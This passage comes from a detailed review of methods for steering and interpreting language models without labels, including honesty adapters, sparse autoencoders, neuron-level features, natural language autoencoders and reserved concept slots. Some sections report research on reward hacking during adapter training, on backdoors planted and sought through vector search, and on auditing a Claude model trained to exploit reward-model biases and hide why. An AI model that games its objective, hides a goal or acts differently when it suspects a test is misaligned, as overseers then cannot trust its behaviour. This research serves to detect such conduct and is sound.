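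a = cos(δ₊, d₀) × cos(δ₋, d₀)

Here cos is the cosine similarity between two vectors. The anti-parallel part of the loss makes *a* negative during training, which means one setting moves the difference along d₀ and the other moves it back.

In the earlier example, d₀ is (2, 1). If δ₊ is (2, 1) and δ₋ is (−1, 0), the cosines are 1 and −0.89, and a is −0.89. If both changes are (1, 0), a is 0.8, so the two settings have the same effect. If the changes are (1, −2) and (−1, 2), they are opposite but at right angles to d₀, and a is 0. Comparing both changes with d₀ rules out this last case, in which the adapter has learned a reversible control for something else.

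Swapping δ₊ and δ₋ gives the same value of a. The formula therefore cannot determine whether +1 makes the model honest or dishonest.

The full loss is more complicated. It uses only a few dimensions of the activations, eight by default, selected partly because the two kinds of prompt differ along them and the adapter can affect them. It also includes two constraints:

- **Coherence.** The adapter may change the model's next-token probabilities only by a limited amount. If steering changes the probabilities of "Paris" and "Berlin" from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the total variation distance is half the sum of the changes, or 0.3. The limit is κ√(H + β), where H measures how uncertain the unsteered model is, and κ and β are fixed settings. Changes within the limit cost nothing, and the penalty rises steeply beyond it.
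- **Ordering.** A measure of the model's preference between the two sides of each pair must rise steadily or fall steadily as α goes from −1 through 0 to +1. Without this constraint, steering can make the model more confident in its original answer without ever changing it.

Clark added the coherence constraint because training kept producing shortcuts. The adapter could get an excellent score by pushing the honest and dishonest activations far apart along a dimension that the model hardly used, with no useful effect on the model's answers. Several simpler penalties failed to prevent this.

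These shortcuts weaken the argument against labels. In a later comment posted as wassname, Clark wrote that internal objectives have "little to no documented cases of reward hacking", meaning high scores without doing the intended task. AntiPaSTO's development produced such cases. Removing human labels stops a model from learning to please its raters, but training can also exploit an internal target.

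### The test on moral dilemmas

Clark trained the adapter on 800 pairs and tested it on DailyDilemmas, a set of 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas. In one, a friend has worked hard to cook a dish you dislike, and you must choose between eating it out of care for your friend and refusing it to be honest about your feelings. The training prompts contain nothing like this, so success would suggest that the adapter had learned something more general than how to respond to the word "honest".

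In the test, the model answers yes or no to a proposed action. Annotations list the values that support or oppose each action, and these determine whether a more honest model should move towards yes or no. Clark added control questions that honesty should not affect, such as simple mathematics and whether the model prefers blue or red.

GPT-4 produced the annotations, though Clark's forum post attributes them to the dataset's creators. Chiu and colleagues had GPT-4 write more than 50,000 dilemmas from short descriptions of everyday actions, list the people involved, and name the values at stake. They then sampled 80 dilemmas from each of 17 topics.

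The researchers compared the dataset with real life by taking 30 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe personal conflicts and finding the three most similar dilemmas for each. They judged about half of these 90 matches to be genuinely similar, with moderate agreement (Cohen's κ of 0.53, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). For five posts, they also found that about 60% of the values GPT-4 named appeared in readers' comments. These checks support the view that the dilemmas are realistic, but they do not show that each honesty label is correct.

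### Working out the score by hand

Clark combines three rates into a single score, Steering F1. A flip is a change from yes to no or from no to yes. Clark first subtracts wrong-way flips on honesty questions from correct ones, setting any negative result to zero. Precision is this net figure divided by the sum of the net figure and the control flips. Recall is the net figure divided by the number of honesty questions. Steering F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with further adjustments described below.

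The May version of the paper gives the following raw rates for Gemma-3-1B, a one-billion-parameter model. The calculation treats the sets of honesty and control questions as equal in size and omits the adjustments.

| | AntiPaSTO | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flips on honesty questions | 29.9% | 10.0% |
| Wrong-way flips on honesty questions | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| Flips on control questions | 47.0% | 13.4% |
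| Net correct flips | 28.0% | 8.7% |
| Precision | 28.0 / 75.0 = 0.373 | 8.7 / 22.1 = 0.394 |
| Recall | 0.280 | 0.087 |
| Unweighted score | 32.0 | 14.3 |
| Published score | 31.2 | 4.5 |

AntiPaSTO's score hardly changes, but prompting's is about three times the published figure, so AntiPaSTO's lead shrinks from a factor of 6.9 to about 2.2. Prompting has slightly higher precision, so AntiPaSTO's entire advantage comes from flipping more answers.

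Most of the discrepancy arises because the published score gives a flip more weight if the unsteered model was confident in its answer. With this weighting, the correct flips from prompting fall from 10.0% to 2.9%, while those from AntiPaSTO fall only from 29.9% to 26.9%. Using the weighted honesty rates in the same calculation, with the control rates unchanged, gives 29.4 for AntiPaSTO and 4.3 for prompting, close to the published scores. The published score also falls when steering leaves too little probability on the permitted answers.

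The weighting accounts for how much easier it is to change an answer the model was unsure about. But by the raw rates, which measure how many answers changed, AntiPaSTO flipped a larger share of control answers than of honesty answers. That is a poor result on the second test of trust, which is whether a method leaves other concepts alone.

Clark's forum post gives much lower control-flip rates than the May version, 2.1% for AntiPaSTO and 8.2% for prompting, although its other rates and final scores are the same. Both sources describe control flips as changed answers to questions that honesty steering should not affect, such as those about favourite colours or mathematics. With the forum post's figures, AntiPaSTO has an unweighted score of 43.0 and a precision of 0.93, compared with 14.9 and 0.51 for prompting. The two sets of figures therefore support opposite conclusions about which method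 is more precise.

### Results across models and values

The next table gives the published scores for eight models, with the raw flip rates for AntiPaSTO. The figures for the three largest models come from the best of several exploratory runs.

| Model | AntiPaSTO score | Prompting score | Correct honesty flips | Control flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 38.7 | 0.0 | 42.9% | 19.9% |
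| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.2 | 0.0 | 14.0% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 31.2 | 4.5 | 29.9% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 2.6 | 13.2% | 19.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5.5 | 0.6 | 6.3% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (best run) | 9.4 | 19.9 | 12.9% | 50.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B (best run) | 43.9 | 17.2 | 51.2% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-14B (best run) | 25.7 | 0.0 or 8.3 | 36.3% | 45.3% |

Clark gives two different prompting scores for Qwen3-14B. AntiPaSTO scored higher than prompting on every model except Llama. Its control flips exceeded its correct honesty flips on every model except the smallest. On seven versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model from different stages of training, AntiPaSTO scored at most 6.4, and on one of them it scored 1.8 while prompting scored 10.8.

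Clark also gives one full example, in which an OLMo model has to decide whether to tell its boss a white lie. A higher score means a stronger preference for telling the lie. The model scored 0.625 unsteered, 1.125 when steered towards honesty and 1.000 when steered towards dishonesty. It answered yes every time. Clark describes these changes as monotonic, but steering in either direction raised the score. One example is weak evidence about the average effect, but here the adapter did not steer the model as its two labels describe.

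The forum post covers only honesty, but Clark reports in the paper's abstract that AntiPaSTO also won on five of the six value axes tested. This suggests that the approach works for more than one pair of words, though each value needs its own adapter, which takes about an hour on one graphics processor for a 4-billion-parameter model.

Simple label-free vectors did badly in the same tests. On Gemma-3-1B, they flipped no answers on either honesty or control questions, and their best score on any model was 6.1, on Qwen3-4B. Clark concludes that training is necessary for steering to carry over to such different situations. However, a vector that changes nothing may simply be too weak, and other work has found directions that transfer well. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* reports that a single honesty direction worked in four new settings. In one, where the model had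 instructions to be dishonest, its honesty rate rose from 53.6% to 81.2%. In a social deduction game, the honest players' win rate rose from 49% to 95%.

Clark did not compare AntiPaSTO with a method trained on labelled dilemmas, arguing that this would defeat the purpose of the test. The results therefore cannot show how much performance a user loses by avoiding labels. They show only that AntiPaSTO usually did better than a short prompt and some simple vectors.

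### Differences between runs

AntiPaSTO's results also depend on the random seed, which sets the adapter's starting values. The standard deviation between seeds is about 5 to 7 points. On Gemma-3-1B, the average score is 31.2, with a standard deviation of 5.3. In a separate set of tests on the same model, the full method averaged 21.4.

Some runs steer more easily towards honesty and others towards dishonesty. Clark examined 500 runs on several models and found that only 8% of questions consistently favoured one direction across seeds. The asymmetry therefore seems to come mostly from the training run, not from a stable bias in the model.

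The method is less predictable on larger models. With the default settings, most starting values failed on the 12- and 14-billion-parameter models, and the same configuration could succeed with one seed and fail with another. Clark did most of the development on models with up to 4 billion parameters because of limited hardware, and attributes the failures to a lack of tuning. A user making a single attempt may not reach the best-run scores in the table.

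The design of the adapter matters even more than the seed. In tests where every version started from the same two words, the full method averaged 21.4. Replacing the adapter with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, reduced the score to 1.0. Choosing at random which dimensions to modify gave 1.8, and removing the coherence constraint gave 5.2.

### The human choices that remain

Clark compares naming the two words to labelling the centres of two clusters instead of every point in them. That is a fair description of the training data, but people make several other decisions:

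- **The two words.** "Honest" could be paired with "dishonest", "evasive" or "tactful".
- **The templates.** Somebody decides that the words describe a persona, as in "You are honest", and chooses the statements or questions that follow.
- **The sign.** The validation examples that settle which end is honest are labels, even though training does not use them.
- **The ordering constraint.** It compares the two prompts in a fixed order, so the method needs to know which prompt in each pair contains which word. The template supplies this automatically for all 800 pairs.
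- **The settings and the runs.** Clark chose the adapter's size, the strength of the constraints, and when each one takes effect. Turning on the ordering constraint from the start reduced the score from about 15 to less than 1. For the larger models, Clark also selected the best runs by their test scores.
- **The measure of success.** Clark first tried to maximise changes in probability, then found that this often made the model more confident in the same answer. Clark switched to counting flips, and later added penalties for wrong-way and control flips.
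- **The value annotations.** GPT-4 supplied them, and the score depends on them.

By the count used here, AntiPaSTO trains on 800 pairs that a template labels automatically, with no human labels on individual examples. Its evaluation uses machine-written labels throughout the dilemmas. These evaluation labels also affect the finished method, because Clark used scores based on them to compare designs and pick runs for the larger models.

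This matters most for the concepts that motivate the approach. Clark could discard a failed honesty run because annotated dilemmas exposed the failure. The training loss is not a reliable substitute, since Clark found that it could look satisfactory while the model's answers stayed the same. Someone steering a concept that people cannot judge could still write two opposite words and train several adapters, but would need another way to find out which adapters worked.

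## The view that the model can supply the concepts and people can name them afterwards

Methods that start from labelled pairs or two opposite words can find only concepts that somebody has already thought of, and a model may rely on others. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, turned the model's activations into text. In one case they found repeated references to the user being a Russian speaker, well before the model wrote any Russian. This led them to faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language.

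The researchers argue that they could hardly have thought of the right question in advance. Somebody has to suspect that "the user is really Russian" before anyone can train a probe for it. They also consider an unprompted finding stronger evidence, because a tool that answers questions about activations might guess yes when asked about Russian. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, warn that tests for a fixed set of concepts can miss representations the model developed for itself.

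In discovery methods, people name the concepts only at the end. Each method still needs a rule for which patterns to look for, and that rule influences the result much as labels would.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation h as a weighted sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + b

Each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, fᵢ is the strength of that feature (zero or more), and b is a fixed offset. A common version of the training minimises

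‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term makes the rebuilt activation accurate. The second adds a cost for every active feature, so most strengths stay at zero.

Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), and the activation is the honest one from the earlier example, (4, 3). The first two directions rebuild it exactly with strengths 4 and 3, for a penalty of 7λ. The third rebuilds it alone with strength 5, for a penalty of 5λ, so training favours it. The calculation doesn't involve honesty, so (0.8, 0.6) could just as well stand for short sentences.

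Researchers name the features after the autoencoder has learned them. They run the autoencoder over a large collection of text, gather the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and have a person or a language model describe what the passages have in common. Feldhus and Kopf give "legal clauses" as an example. An experimenter can then pick a feature by its name and use its direction as a steering vector, although this worked poorly on AxBench.

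People therefore choose the text, the size of the dictionary and the value of λ before training, and they or a model name the features afterwards. The text matters because a concept that rarely appears in it may get no feature of its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the resulting gaps as unpredictable.

### The case for using single neurons

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. A neuron here is one hidden unit in a feed-forward block, and it adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for its concepts uses the same neurons for unrelated ones.

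In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1's hard-to-interpret neurons. Cammarata blames problems in the network's design, made worse by weak tools for studying it. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in a network of the same size, trained on the same data, with later design improvements. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), Cammarata estimates that in language models about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job.

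If this is right, researchers can skip the autoencoder and the choices that go into training it, though they still have to name the neurons. Other work supports parts of the claim. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that responds to many unrelated inputs can still do well on this measure if it adds the same concept each time.

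It is less clear how many neurons are involved. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, studied a Qwen model that switches on only some groups of neurons for each token. They kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected groups and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the increase in error within the same limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons per token rose about twentyfold, so tracing a single prediction in the largest model would mean examining far more neurons.

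These measurements also depend on the prompts. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one purpose of this research is to anticipate problems nobody has seen yet. A description that fits a neuron on familiar text may not help people do that.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical safety tasks. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activated them most, and the words they made the model more likely to produce. These neurons, selected without labelled examples, usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on such examples, but they steered models about as well as trained methods. Somebody still had to decide what kind of text or behaviour to look for, and measuring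 detection requires labelled test cases.

### Vectors that change later layers the most

Another approach looks for vectors with large effects inside the model. The experimenter chooses a prompt, an early layer, a later layer and a length R, and then searches for a vector θ that maximises

Σₜ ‖zₜ(θ) − zₜ(0)‖², with ‖θ‖ = R

Here zₜ(θ) is the later layer's activation at token t when the experimenter adds θ at the early layer, and zₜ(0) is the activation without it. The search starts from a random vector and improves it in small steps. The experimenter then looks for more vectors at right angles to those already found, and reads the model's output with each vector added to see what that vector does.

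The formula includes no concept and no desired answer. The method relies on most random vectors having little effect. In the first experiments, in 2024, random vectors of the same length usually just made the model rephrase its answer. A vector with a large effect on later layers is therefore likely to point along a direction that the model uses.

One of these experiments used a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters and a prompt that encouraged it to answer arithmetic questions immediately. Without a vector, the model got 11% of similar questions right. Of 32 vectors trained on that one prompt, seven made the model work through the problem in steps, and one of the seven raised accuracy to 63%. The training contained no examples of step-by-step working.

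In another test, the experimenter trained the model to say it loved cheese whenever the first two numbers in a problem were both zero. Of 100 vectors then trained on an ordinary problem, at least one made the model say this. The search failed to find a subtler planted behaviour, in which certain numbers made the model multiply instead of add. The experimenter knew what to look for only because both behaviours were planted, so in a real audit the second would have gone unnoticed.

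Some vectors gave the model's answers a coherent theme but damaged its knowledge. One made a larger Qwen model answer "How can I tame a cat?" with instructions for the video game Minecraft. The steered model recommended fish for taming wolves, which does not work in the game. The unsteered model answered correctly when the question mentioned Minecraft.

People have to choose the prompt, the layers and the length of the vectors, and then interpret the results. As with other steering vectors, the experimenter has to find the useful range of lengths by trial. Many vectors within that range are still uninteresting, so a person has to pick out the ones worth naming. The objective also favours whatever is easy to change, which may not be what matters most. It can push the activations into states that no ordinary prompt would produce, and an auditor can learn little about normal use from behaviour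 found there.

The 2024 experiments also trained adapters instead of vectors. One adapter made the model do arithmetic in Portuguese, but with mistakes that varied with the numbers. Mack and colleagues have since developed the approach in a 2026 paper. *Sampling Reveals Style* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) describes that work as learning interpretable adapters that bring out hidden behaviours.

### Styles found by sampling many answers

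Mallavarapu and Gu use a cheaper source of variation, the differences between a model's own answers to one prompt. Their method has five steps:

1. Sample 30 answers to the same prompt, with enough randomness for them to differ.
2. For each answer, average the activations in the second-to-last layer over all its tokens.
3. Use principal component analysis to find the two directions along which these 30 averages vary most.
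4. Steer the model both ways along each direction, at strengths of +0.6 and −0.6.
5. Show the two resulting texts to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which gives a one-word name for the main difference in style and decides which text has more of it.

For a message celebrating a project launch, moving along one direction changed the greeting from "Hey Team!" to "Greetings esteemed colleagues", and the Llama model named that direction "Formality". Nobody had asked for formality or labelled any message as formal. The same model also did the sign calibration.

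To test the method, eight annotators read 20 prompts and listed up to five style controls they would like for each. On Qwen3.5-4B, the best of four models, 72.8% of the discovered directions matched something an annotator had requested. The method recovered 43.6% of each annotator's requests on average. The most it could have recovered was 51.7%, because it had only two directions per prompt.

A second model measured how similar two names were in meaning, and pairs above a chosen threshold counted as matches, so the first figure is somewhat uncertain. In a single run, 62.5% of the directions matched at that threshold, but only 25% did when the names had to be identical. Some leniency is reasonable, since "snarkiness" and "sarcasm" describe much the same thing. For comparison, the researchers applied the same analysis to a general-purpose numerical summary of each answer's text instead of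 the model's activations. Only 38.4% of those directions matched, and many reflected answer length.

The annotators also rated how well each name fitted the two steered texts. Of their 320 ratings, 75.6% were 4 or 5 out of 5. This is direct human evidence that the names are reasonable, which few of the other methods have. But the annotators saw the proposed name before rating it, so the result doesn't show that they would have chosen it themselves.

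The method worked much worse on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek chat model, where only 35.3% of directions matched a request. The model's answers varied most in format and structure, and the analysis picked up that variation instead of style. In preliminary tests, Mallavarapu and Gu found that vectors from labelled contrast pairs steered more strongly. They suggest using sampling to find the available styles, then a small labelled set to control them.

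### Natural language autoencoders

The method behind the discovery about Russian, the natural language autoencoder, replaces the dictionary of features with ordinary text. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into a written explanation, and the reconstructor turns the explanation back into an activation. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Take an activation h from a chosen layer while the model processes ordinary text.
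2. Insert h into the verbaliser's prompt, in the place where a token's numbers would normally go. The verbaliser writes an explanation of 4–5 short passages.
3. Give only the explanation to the reconstructor, which produces an estimate ĥ.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖², and use reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for explanations that lead to a small error.

The reconstruction score is the fraction of variance explained:

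1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the reconstructor has an error of 0.3, the score is 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached scores of 0.6–0.8 on three Claude models. The score does not measure whether an explanation is true, or even whether a person can read it.

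### What the first training stage fixes in advance

A plain copy of the model cannot act as a verbaliser because it was never trained to process an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore start with supervised training. They cut off passages of text at random points, and Claude Opus 4.5 writes a description of each. The verbaliser learns to produce the description from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This brings the reconstruction score to about 0.3–0.4.

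In the prompt for these descriptions, the researchers ask Claude to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of the passage. Claude must list the four or five features most useful for predicting the next words, and the last feature must describe how the passage ends. The prompt suggests types of feature such as grammar, genre and tone. The researchers write that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness", and they expect it to introduce unknown biases. Claude's descriptions use short paragraphs with topic headings, and this style persisted through the rest of the training.

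Therefore, only the method's second stage is label-free. The first stage uses a machine-written description of every passage, and people wrote the prompt that shaped those descriptions. In some early runs without the first stage, the explanations turned into garbled text while the reconstruction score kept rising.

Other researchers have tested how much the first stage matters, using Anthropic's code and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. They first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps, about 12% of the training. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions, the share of explanations that mentioned the city fell to 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. So reinforcement learning can remove material that does not help the reconstructor.

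They then told Claude to make every statement in its descriptions false. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the finished explanations against 1,000 new passages, giving partial credit for claims that were partly right.

| Descriptions in the first stage | Reconstruction score after first stage | Final reconstruction score | Claims judged true after first stage | Claims judged true at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
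| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two versions ended with nearly the same reconstruction score, but one made true claims roughly ten times as often. In the ordinary version, reinforcement learning raised the score but made the claims less accurate. A high reconstruction score is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is true.

The false descriptions still contained some useful information. Claude nearly always quoted the correct last words of the passage, and an autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each description reached a score of 0.67. The reconstructor may rely mostly on that paragraph.

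The test used one small model and less data than Anthropic used, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models. The same researchers put the accuracy of Anthropic's version for Claude Opus 4.6 at 64% for claims about the theme of a passage, 28% for named people or things, and 24% for details. All these figures are for claims that people can check against the text. The main reason to use the method is to learn about the model's own processing, and people can't check claims about that in the same way.

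Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to look for themes and claims that recur across several tokens, because recurring claims are more likely to be true. They also check the explanations against other methods. In one case, Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, after a rigged tool returned 492. The explanations suggested that the model had already computed 491 before calling the tool, and an analysis based on sparse autoencoder features supported this account.

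### Results in auditing and steering

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method in an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. Its training data included a made-up research paper listing 52 biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. One bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the Claude model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal the reason.

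An AI agent then investigated the model and succeeded if it identified the common cause of the odd behaviour. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with the new method but no access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time. Agents without the method succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, for example, but not the idea of exploiting a reward model.

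This is encouraging for discovery, since neither autoencoder's training text contained the made-up paper. But the researchers chose a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias, and explanations from a later layer did not mention reward models. An auditor facing an unfamiliar problem would not know which layer to choose. The natural language autoencoder also gave no benefit when agents could search the early training data, because a simple search for "reward model" quickly found the paper.

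People also helped define success. Two researchers graded 22 audit reports by hand and revised the instructions for a Claude grader until its verdicts matched theirs. The grader then assessed all the reports.

Anthropic also used the explanations to look for signs that a model was treating its situation as a test. It found them on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Two researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97%. This shows that the grader classified the explanations correctly, but it doesn't test whether they described the model accurately.

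To answer that second question, the researchers changed conditions that should affect the result. Making prompts more realistic tended to reduce the signs of a test, and steering the model towards "this is a test" increased them. The steering vector came from two matching prompts, only one of which described a test. Some of the support for the discovery method therefore came from a contrast pair that people had designed.

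Researchers can also use the explanations to steer the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing the second line of a couplet, its explanation gave "rabbit" as the planned rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation. They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited versions into activations, then added the difference to the model at one token. The steering worked about half the time, and some of the new endings were awkward.

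In a second experiment, the model's instructions offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered with the difference, which produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector did. This is better evidence than the rhyme experiment, because the edit did not contain the new answer. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

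### Whether automatic names match what a feature does

Most automatic names for a feature describe what activates it, but steering depends on what the feature does to the model's output. Feldhus and Kopf found that most automatic tests of names are also correlational. In the most common test, a language model uses the name to predict how strongly the feature will respond to each word in a text. When researchers at OpenAI introduced this test in 2023, only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL had names that scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Even a high score is hard to interpret, because the language model may have predicted well despite a vague name.

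How well a name fits a feature also depends on the examples used to choose it. *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) studied this in image models by having GPT-4.1 name features from sample images and then use the names to predict which new images would activate the features. With images of human tissue, names based on the most strongly activating samples scored 63.6%, where chance is 50%, and names based on a wider range scored up to 69.9%. A feature for weak staining, for example, may respond most strongly to empty slides, which are poor examples of weakly stained tissue. With computer-generated faces, names based on more strongly activating samples were generally better, so no single rule for choosing examples worked best in every case.

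Automatic names scored 85.2% when the directions came from labelled facial attributes, close to the 88.2% for the true names. Automatic naming can therefore work well when the direction is good. A newly discovered feature has no true name to compare with, so a low score could mean either that the name is bad or that the feature matches no simple concept.

A stricter test is to activate the feature and check whether the output changes as the name predicts. Feldhus and Kopf list only a few studies that do this, and they found that human checks are less common in this field than in related ones. Checking the output matters because a description can omit a feature's effect on it. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer. Its automatic description, based on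 when it activates, does not mention John. Somebody who searched the descriptions for "John" to stop the model from writing it would miss this neuron.

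## The view that a fixed list of concepts can replace most labels

A name added after training may not fit what the feature does, as with the neuron that promotes "John". Some researchers therefore choose the names first. People write a list of concepts, training reserves a place in the model for each one, and a rule or a labelling model supplies the examples. To steer towards a listed concept, a user looks up its direction instead of searching for it.

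A fixed list is attractive mainly because people make one decision per concept instead of one per example. Others can also read the list and object to it before training begins. Yang and colleagues point out in presenting AlignSAE that, with an ordinary sparse autoencoder, somebody has to find the right feature after training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that two training runs can produce models that perform equally well but organise their internal states differently, so an explanation of one may not hold for the other. A fixed list at least gives every run the same named concepts.

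Training still needs labels that link the listed concepts to examples. Researchers have studied how many labels it needs, and who can supply them, in a tiny network that handles colours, a small language model trained on invented biographies, and a language model with 8 billion parameters.

### Anchoring one colour

*Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) uses the fewest labels. Its small autoencoders turn a colour's red, green and blue values into an activation of four or five numbers, then rebuild the colour from it. Every activation z has length 1, so activations differ only in direction.

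Before training, the researchers decided that red would lie along the first dimension, v = (1, 0, 0, 0). The training loss has three parts:

- The first is the error in the rebuilt colour.
- The second keeps colours apart. For each pair of activations, it raises their cosine similarity to the power of 100. A similarity of 0.9 adds almost nothing, while 0.99 adds 0.37.
- The third is the anchor, 1 − z·v, which is zero when the activation points exactly along v. It applies only to colours labelled red.

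On average, 83 of the 96,064 training samples had the label, or about 0.09%. The researchers' code assigned these labels partly at random to imitate imperfect labelling. The labelled samples were enough to organise the related colours around the anchor in all 60 training runs.

To suppress red, the researchers subtract the part of the activation that lies along the anchor:

z′ = z − (z·v)v

This turns (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) into (0, 0.6, 0, 0). The squared error for pure red rose from 0 to 0.28, close to the 0.25 that rebuilding red as mid-grey would give. The error for six other test colours, including lime, cyan and white, did not change.

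Deleting red permanently was harder. Setting the first dimension's weights to zero also destroyed cyan, because the loss had drawn red to that dimension without keeping other colours out. The researchers fixed this by also pushing all colours away from the dimension during training, most strongly at the start. Deletion then affected only red. The push needed no extra labels because it applied to every sample.

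These results come from the best models, which the researchers chose from 60 runs partly by how selectively they could suppress or delete red, though suppression was consistently selective across the runs. A larger limitation is that a colour's three input values fully determine how red it is, so the researchers had an exact answer for every colour when they compared models. Whether a sentence is honest depends on what the speaker believes, which the text may not reveal. Fraser and Wielopolski hope that developers will anchor a few safety-critical concepts in large models, but the 0.09% figure doesn't indicate how many labels honesty would need.

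### Reserved slots in GPT-2

AlignSAE applies a similar idea to an existing language model. Yang and colleagues used a list of six relations: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They invented 1,000 people, wrote synthetic biographies containing these details, and fine-tuned GPT-2 to memorise the biographies and answer questions about them.

They then froze the model and trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations at the last token of each question. It had 100,000 ordinary features and six reserved slots, one per relation. For the first 50 passes through the data, it learned mainly to rebuild the activations. For the next 100, the researchers added three main terms to the loss:

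- The binding term turns the strengths of the six slots into probabilities that sum to 1, and penalises a low probability for the correct relation. If the university slot has strength 3 and the others have strength 0, the probability of "university" is e³/(e³ + 5) = 0.80 and the penalty is −log 0.80 = 0.22. If all six are equal, the penalty is 1.79.
- The separation term penalises correlations between the slots and the ordinary features, so that information about the relation stays in the slots.
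- The answer term trains a small extra network to predict the answer from the six slots alone.

The answer term requires the slots to carry more information than their names suggest. There are 341 universities in the biographies, so to predict the right one, the slots must carry information about which university it is, as well as that the question is about a university. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes this kind of problem as concept leakage and gives the example of a "sports" concept that also contains hidden information about gender.

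The slots nevertheless identified the relations well at layer 6, in the middle of the model. The strongest slot there was the correct one for every training question and for 91.2% of questions with unfamiliar wording. At layer 0, it was correct for 16.5% of the questions with unfamiliar wording, about what guessing among six slots would give.

To test control, the researchers asked about one relation and added the direction for another. For example, they asked where somebody went to college and added the direction for "major". The swap succeeded only if the model gave that person's actual major. At layer 6, 54% of swaps succeeded at strength 1, 85% at strength 2 and 23% at strength 10. About three-quarters of the failures at strength 2 still gave the right kind of answer, such as the wrong major, so about 96% of all answers at that strength were of the right kind. This is stronger evidence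 than a model's rating of free text, because each swap has one correct answer in a table.

An ordinary sparse autoencoder spread each relation over hundreds or thousands of features, while AlignSAE usually needed about one. This is expected, because the binding term directly trains AlignSAE to do this. The comparison does not show whether a reserved slot steers better than a mean difference computed from the same labels.

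The template that produced each question determines its relation, so no person had to label the questions. But every training question had a label, so AlignSAE reduces the work of finding features but does little to reduce the number of labels. The binding term assumes that exactly one listed concept applies to each question. A reply can be both honest and polite, so a list of such concepts would need a different loss. Yang and colleagues tested only questions with a single relation.

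### Who labelled Steerling-8B's training text

Steerling-8B is the main test of a concept list in a full language model. The company that built it, Guide Labs, ran all the tests described below, so the results are a developer's claims about its own product. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, it prepared the list and the labels in four steps:

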